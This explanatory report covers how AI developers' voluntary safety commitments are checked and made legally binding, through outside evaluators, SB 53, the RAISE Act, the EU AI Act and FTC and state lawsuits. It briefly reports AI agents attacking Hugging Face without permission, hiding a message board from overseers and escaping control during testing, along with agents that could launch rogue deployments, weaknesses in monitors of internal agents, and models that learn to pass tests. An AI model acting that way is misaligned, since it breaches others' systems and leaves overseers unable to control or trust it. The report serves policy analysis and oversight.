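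For AI, each feature exists only in part. There is still no agreed unit for a precise standard, as the argument over pretraining loss shows. METR has reviewed one company in depth with its permission, but nobody reviews all the leading developers on a schedule. California and New York have laws on frontier models, but there is no federal equivalent. Review would also have to be much faster than in finance, because a leading developer may release several generations of models in the 28 months that Monaco spent on the grey list.

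### Who could do for AI what banks do for the FATF?

Chip suppliers have the most power over developers but little incentive to use it. A large bank that drops its customers in Haiti gives up little revenue, but Nvidia would lose a large share of its sales by refusing the leading AI companies. It would refuse them only if selling to them cost it more, which fines can ensure. In 2023 the United States fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences. A government could similarly penalise sales to any developer that refused outside review. The government would then be using suppliers to enforce a legal duty, much as financial regulators use banks.

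The largest cloud providers are too close to the developers to police them impartially. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google is itself a leading developer. A provider that cut off a careless customer might damage its own investment, and if it cut off a competitor, others could not be sure of its motive. Smaller providers are more independent, but the biggest training runs do not depend on them.

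Insurers look better suited to the job, since a safer customer costs them less. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to their customers' factories because they had to pay for explosions. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and there are none for the worst AI accidents. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI.

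A developer also has limited reason to insure against damage that exceeds its own worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so it has no financial reason to buy insurance for the rest. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power. American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits their total liability. Compulsory insurance could make AI developers submit to inspections for ordinary accidents, but it would do little about a race that each company expects to win.

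Investors are an even weaker prospect. They leave a grey-listed country because they might lose money there, but a developer that cuts corners may be worth more until something goes wrong. A bad review would lower its share price only if investors expected fines or lost customers to follow, and those would have to come from someone else.

As with the Basel banking standards, regulators of large markets could enforce a non-binding AI standard. The European Union, Japan and others could admit only models from developers that meet a common standard of outside review, wherever the developer is based. American companies would risk losing significant sales, but Chinese developers that sell mostly at home would have less to lose. The larger gap is that this approach would not cover models a company uses only internally, because the company does not need market access for them.

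## What AI companies did with their voluntary commitments

Leading AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, with no bank or regulator ready to penalise them for breaking one.

| Commitments | Companies | Main promises | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 in 2023, Apple in 2024 | Test models before release, protect their weights, report on their abilities and limits | None |
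| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023, with a reporting framework from February 2025 | About 20 organisations in the first round of reports | Answer a questionnaire on managing risks | The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model that is too risky | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits, review by a board committee | Auditors that the companies hire |
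| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10, depending on the copy | Shutdown mechanisms, and outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

The Seoul commitments have the strictest wording. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The Hiroshima framework requires less, since a company can comply by describing what it does, even if it does very little.

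In July, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the US government was negotiating standards for the release of advanced models. President Trump announced the resulting Joint Commitment on 29 September after meeting the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept outside assessments and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a motive to do that,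 but they can't see inside one another's laboratories.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the government's task force and the companies had set deadlines for four goals of the "nonbinding accord". By 31 December each company must have an internal team to monitor model safety and an external auditor to do the same. Missing the date carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported. (Some lists name SpaceX in place of xAI, which it bought in February.)

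The dates at least let outsiders recognise a breach, since anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. Finding out what the auditor is allowed to see will be harder. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the agreement as a path to self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

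Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of whether companies kept their 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on research into societal risks became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then scored 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

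The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

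Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, so a company could protect its weights and still score zero if it didn't disclose this. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it prevents theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about security, but it shows how little outsiders could check. The method could also have scored companies too high, because it relied on their own documents and ignored leaks and press reports.

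The wording of the commitments made compliance hard to judge. The first seven signatories' promises applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Taken literally, that wording covered none of the models of a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording for the next eight signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own current best.

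Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models (having testers try to make them misbehave) before they promised the White House they would. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about shallow treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did to meet each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

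Companies did about as badly in later assessments. In Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria changed between editions. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities.

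### Late reports and missing ones

Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. METR's list from that month includes frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. xAI met the February deadline only with a draft, then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

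Companies had more trouble with reports on individual models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month.

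Google and OpenAI could both defend themselves because the commitments left important words undefined. Google was late if "release" means the day the public can first use a model, but it may have been on time if "release" means the end of an experimental phase. A one-sentence definition in the original text could have settled this. The delay matters because a safety report can help people outside the company decide whether and how to use a model, and millions may already be using it by the time the report appears.

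### Companies that rewrote their own rules

A company can also withdraw a commitment instead of breaking it. In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, after staff protested its work on a Pentagon drone programme. It removed the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. This was probably the most direct reversal by any company on Asilomar principle 18, and no government or other signatory had standing to object.

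In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and make sure that relaxing the safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

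This clause makes OpenAI's restraint depend on what its rivals do, like a player's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It could encourage competitors to keep their safeguards if they believed OpenAI would otherwise drop some of its own. But OpenAI alone judges whether the condition holds, and it can't easily check a rival's safeguards. As more companies adopt such a clause, it also becomes easier for the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone.

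Anthropic retreated the furthest. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much narrower commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. His reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, since a pause by one company might only let a less cautious one take the lead, but it applied equally in 2023, when rivals were also racing. The original promise was valuable because Anthropic made it without waiting for them.

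In return Anthropic promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. These gave outsiders something more specific to examine than a promise to stop training had. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall level of risk. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

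### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, as the first step of his pacing plan, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

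Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive, but it would let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks, equipment and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in certain categories and decides what falls into those categories.

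The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

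METR accepts part of this. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied that it had audited anyone or meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it accepts free use of models, and it reports raising commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. It therefore depends on the companies mainly for access rather than money, and a company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite METR back.

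### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR began a large study of Anthropic in August, before the September pledges. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

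The assessment, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds more certain than METR was. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

| Evidence or judgement | Estimate |
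|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times the earlier rate |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The 80% figure is a guess about causes, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, since an engineer who writes code in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

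When Anthropic publicly described a result from its own warning system, it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

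METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further on her own blog, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Outside review revealed a disagreement that nobody could have seen from the public document, but could not settle it, because Anthropic sets the threshold and decides what follows from crossing it.

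#### What Anthropic removed

To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for these conclusions, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. METR used its right to disclose that material was redacted to list important evidence it could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell what specialists could reasonably disagree about.

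Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. Details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race the evaluators were meant to help control, and those details can leak from an outside body. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

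The evidence most useful to a competitor is often also the best evidence of how fast a company is moving. If the company decides what to remove, the public will usually lose the most relevant part. A public body with the right to see the full text and a duty to keep it secret could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details that would help competitors, but no such arrangement covers Anthropic's assessment.

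Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Lifland considers this check necessary for nearly every form of pacing. Anthropic publishes figures on this split, but METR has not verified them. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

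### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for particular projects. Apollo Research is to send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The other two groups, Transluce and Goodfire, both study the inner workings of models.

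Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge, because each group gets only the access its own project requires. An employee who notices something odd can follow it into another team's files, but a visitor with access to one training run may never learn of another. The limited access is easier to secure, though, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House agreement and did not mention the pledge.

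Apollo's terms also show how much evaluators depend on a company's cooperation after they arrive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is useful protection against a company that stays silent but does little for an employee who describes a practice that left no written record.

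Outside testers have found problems that the companies could fix. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The results came out in October. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the live system, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. METR had found weaknesses at Anthropic in a similar exercise in March.

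Even full access may not be enough for outsiders to assess a model's risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is scientifically premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Unlike financial auditors, evaluators have no settled method for determining whether a model would resist human control, and a model that does well on the tests may only have learned to pass them. If Cotra is right, companies could hire every auditor the White House agreement requires by 31 December and still leave the main safety question unanswered.

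### Which promises lasted

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how good practices spread without law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Altman's pledge fits this account, since it came within days of Amodei's. So does the release of loss curves, which OpenAI published in November and Anthropic matched twelve days later. Published safety frameworks, red-teaming and model cards are now normal at the largest American developers, and a company that omits one has to explain why.

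These practices demand fairly little of a company, and some help it recruit staff or win customers. Companies have been much worse at keeping promises that would put them behind their competitors. Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop even if its rivals continued, and OpenAI reserved the right to lower its standards if its rivals lowered theirs. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day Trump announced the Joint Commitment that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing.

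Some evidence suggests that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 after a series of incidents, though this was to their disadvantage and no law required it. But each company chose when to slow down and when to speed up again, so a rival could not have relied on either to maintain the slowdown. Concern for reputation also does little to restrain conduct that outsiders cannot see, including most decisions about internal models.

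Amodei no longer thinks that example is enough. In his November essay, he calls for laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and how fast AI may improve itself. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support outside evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence.

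## How a voluntary promise becomes legally binding

Suppose an AI developer states on its website, "We will test for dangerous capabilities before release," then releases a model without testing how well it can carry out cyberattacks. If the statement is only a pledge, nobody can sue the company for breaking it, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and the public gave nothing in return. Several kinds of law can make such a pledge legally binding.

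| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General | The company broke its own published safety plan or misled the public about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company's testing fell short of the Act's standard | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
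| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | The promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | Court orders, plus fines under state law |
| Securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | A false statement that mattered to investors, often with intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, or fines |
| Sales contract | The customer | A broken term and a resulting loss | Damages, often capped |
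| Government purchase | The Justice Department, or an insider suing on its behalf | A knowingly false claim that mattered to the decision to pay | Three times the government's loss, plus a fine per claim |
| Private suit | Anyone with an injury of their own | A breach of some existing law | Damages or a court order |

### Laws that hold companies to their own plans

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these companies must each publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is roughly the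 risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

In the example, the Attorney General would have to prove that the framework called for a cyberattack test and that the company released the model without one. The company would commit a separate violation if it misled the public about following its framework, unless it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds. But SB 53 doesn't prescribe a particular test, so if the company had promised in its framework to test only for help with biological weapons, the June release might well have been legal.

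A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 depended on this kind of wording. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A company in this position has both written the rule and chosen the tests used to show that it complied.

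#### Incidents and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, but the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

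Most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had set up a hidden message board, so there was at least an argument for reporting. A drafter could remove the doubt by making any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers reportable.

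Whistleblower protection under SB 53 depends on a person's job. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company and monthly updates on the company's response. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

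An engineer on the testing team who reported the skipped test would therefore have strong protection, while a salesperson who heard about it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees the AI law covers.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law resembles California's but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The final version uses California's revenue threshold. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later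 one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Developers will have only 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, and private individuals cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The larger difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Similar delegation let vague antitrust law harden over time. If companies' frameworks prove too loose, the office may be able to tighten the requirements without new legislation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

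### A code that helps companies show compliance

The EU's AI Act makes testing a legal duty, whether or not a company has promised to do it. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce the serious risks they find. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

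The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet that duty. Signing is voluntary. Signatories promise to adopt a safety framework, to report to the Commission's AI Office on each model before it enters the EU market, and in most cases to let independent outsiders evaluate it. They can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means.

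More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed. Companies that refuse to sign are still subject to the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. It had said that during that first year it would work with signatories and treat those that did not fully comply as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

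This route would make the June release much harder to defend. The code names cyberattacks among the risks that every signatory must assess, so a signatory could not leave them out of its framework as it might in California. The Commission would have to show that the missing test made the evaluation inadequate, but not that anyone had relied on the company's website.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. Suppose that skipping the test lets a company release its model a week earlier and earn an extra $100 million, and that the authorities have a 50% chance of proving the breach. SB 53's expected penalty for one violation is then at most $500,000. If the company has an annual turnover of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine is $600 million, which gives an expected penalty of up to $300 million. This invented example leaves out damage to the company's reputation, but a $1 million cap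 cannot by itself deter a breach this profitable.

SB 53's main purpose, however, is to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

### Promises that mislead customers

American consumer law can apply to a company's safety promise even if no AI law mentions it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer suffered a loss, and it presumes that explicit claims are material.

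"We will test for dangerous capabilities before release" is an explicit claim. If a company said this and ran no tests, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the company had tested for biological weapons but not cyberattacks, because it could say that the sentence never mentioned cyberattacks. The FTC would then have to show that a reasonable customer would have expected a cyberattack test.

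A first violation usually brings an order and no fine, but violating the order can be expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A similar order against an AI developer could turn its promise to test into a legal duty lasting 20 years, with outside assessments during that period.

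The FTC is now examining AI companies' safety practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. Neither a subpoena nor a demand for testimony is a finding of wrongdoing.

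#### California and Florida against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have gone further. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its caption does not cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped.

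California's suit treats voluntary safety statements much as the FTC treated Facebook's privacy promises. The state still has to prove its allegations. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation, plus any profits from the practices. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million customers who had seen a misleading statement. California courts have sometimes counted violations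 broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, based on how many times its misleading marketing for pelvic implants had circulated.

A subpoena does not guarantee full disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But unlike an evaluator invited in by a company, the state can ask a judge to order more disclosure.

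Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive practices law, among other claims. The Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry an executive more than a fine the company can easily pay. In September, Florida asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would go well beyond enforcing OpenAI's promises.

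### Investors, customers and government buyers

The same promise carries more risk once a company sells shares to the public. People who buy shares in an initial public offering can sue over a false statement in the offering documents if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Unlike investors in most other securities suits, they do not have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, or that the falsehood caused their loss.

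Tense matters because Congress gives companies some protection for statements about the future, such as "We will test," if they add meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover an initial public offering. "We test every model before release" is a statement of fact, and in the example it is false.

Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from its systems' autonomous actions. Such a warning can mislead if it presents a harm that has already happened as a mere possibility, and American courts have let investors sue companies over this. So securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose incidents, though only those that investors would care about. If the share price didn't move when the skipped test came to light, investors would have little to recover.

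Dean and Larsen, who want compute disclosures to end up in financial filings, suggest that companies put them in their SB 53 frameworks first.

A business customer can also have the promise written into its contract with the developer. If an untested model damaged the customer's systems, the customer would have to prove only that the developer broke the term and that the customer suffered a loss. But suppliers usually cap what they owe, often at one year's fees. A customer paying $2 million a year might recover no more than that after an attack that caused $50 million in losses. A hacked company with no contract with the developer could not bring this claim.

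Government contracts are more powerful. If a federal agency made testing a condition of payment and the developer knowingly billed for a model it had not tested, the developer could owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the false billing can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's lawsuit alleging that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win federal contracts. A share of the recovery gives insiders a financial reason to speak, which SB 53 does not.

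Federal purchasing can also weaken state law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

### A private suit over the Hugging Face attack

A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the same attack seven weeks before California did. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. Duball calls the case a class action, but the other reports describe a single organisation suing over its own injury.

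Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the public sue over a broken safety framework, so LASST relies on older law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the argument. California's computer crime law forbids accessing a system "knowingly and without permission", and the state's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business conduct. A newer law, AB 316, stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

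LASST faces two difficulties. It must show that it was injured itself, and it cites the dozens of hours it says its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. This may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly" will probably be harder. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST must still convince the court that OpenAI knew of the access. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

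Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but it has not joined the suit. LASST's founder attributed this to "structural reasons". A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may prefer not to sue one.

In the example, a private suit would do little about the skipped test. But if the model later broke into someone's network, the victim could use the broken promise as evidence that the developer knew which precautions were reasonable and left one out.

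### How companies can avoid liability

Liability for broken promises gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments. "We will test every model for cyberattack capabilities and publish the results before release" is easy to enforce, while "We conduct appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break, and courts often dismiss such statements as too vague for anyone to have relied on. SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing matters that every framework must cover, but it lets each company set its own standard. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summarised the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The EU's approach is stronger on this point because a company can't remove a duty by rewriting its own promise.

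SB 53 also lets a company change its framework at any time, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would allow a company to drop the cyberattack test on 1 June, release its model on 2 June and tell the public at the end of the month. The ban on misleading statements might apply if the company left the old version online in the meantime. A law could close this gap by making each change take effect only 30 days after publication, and by applying the old framework to any model already in training.

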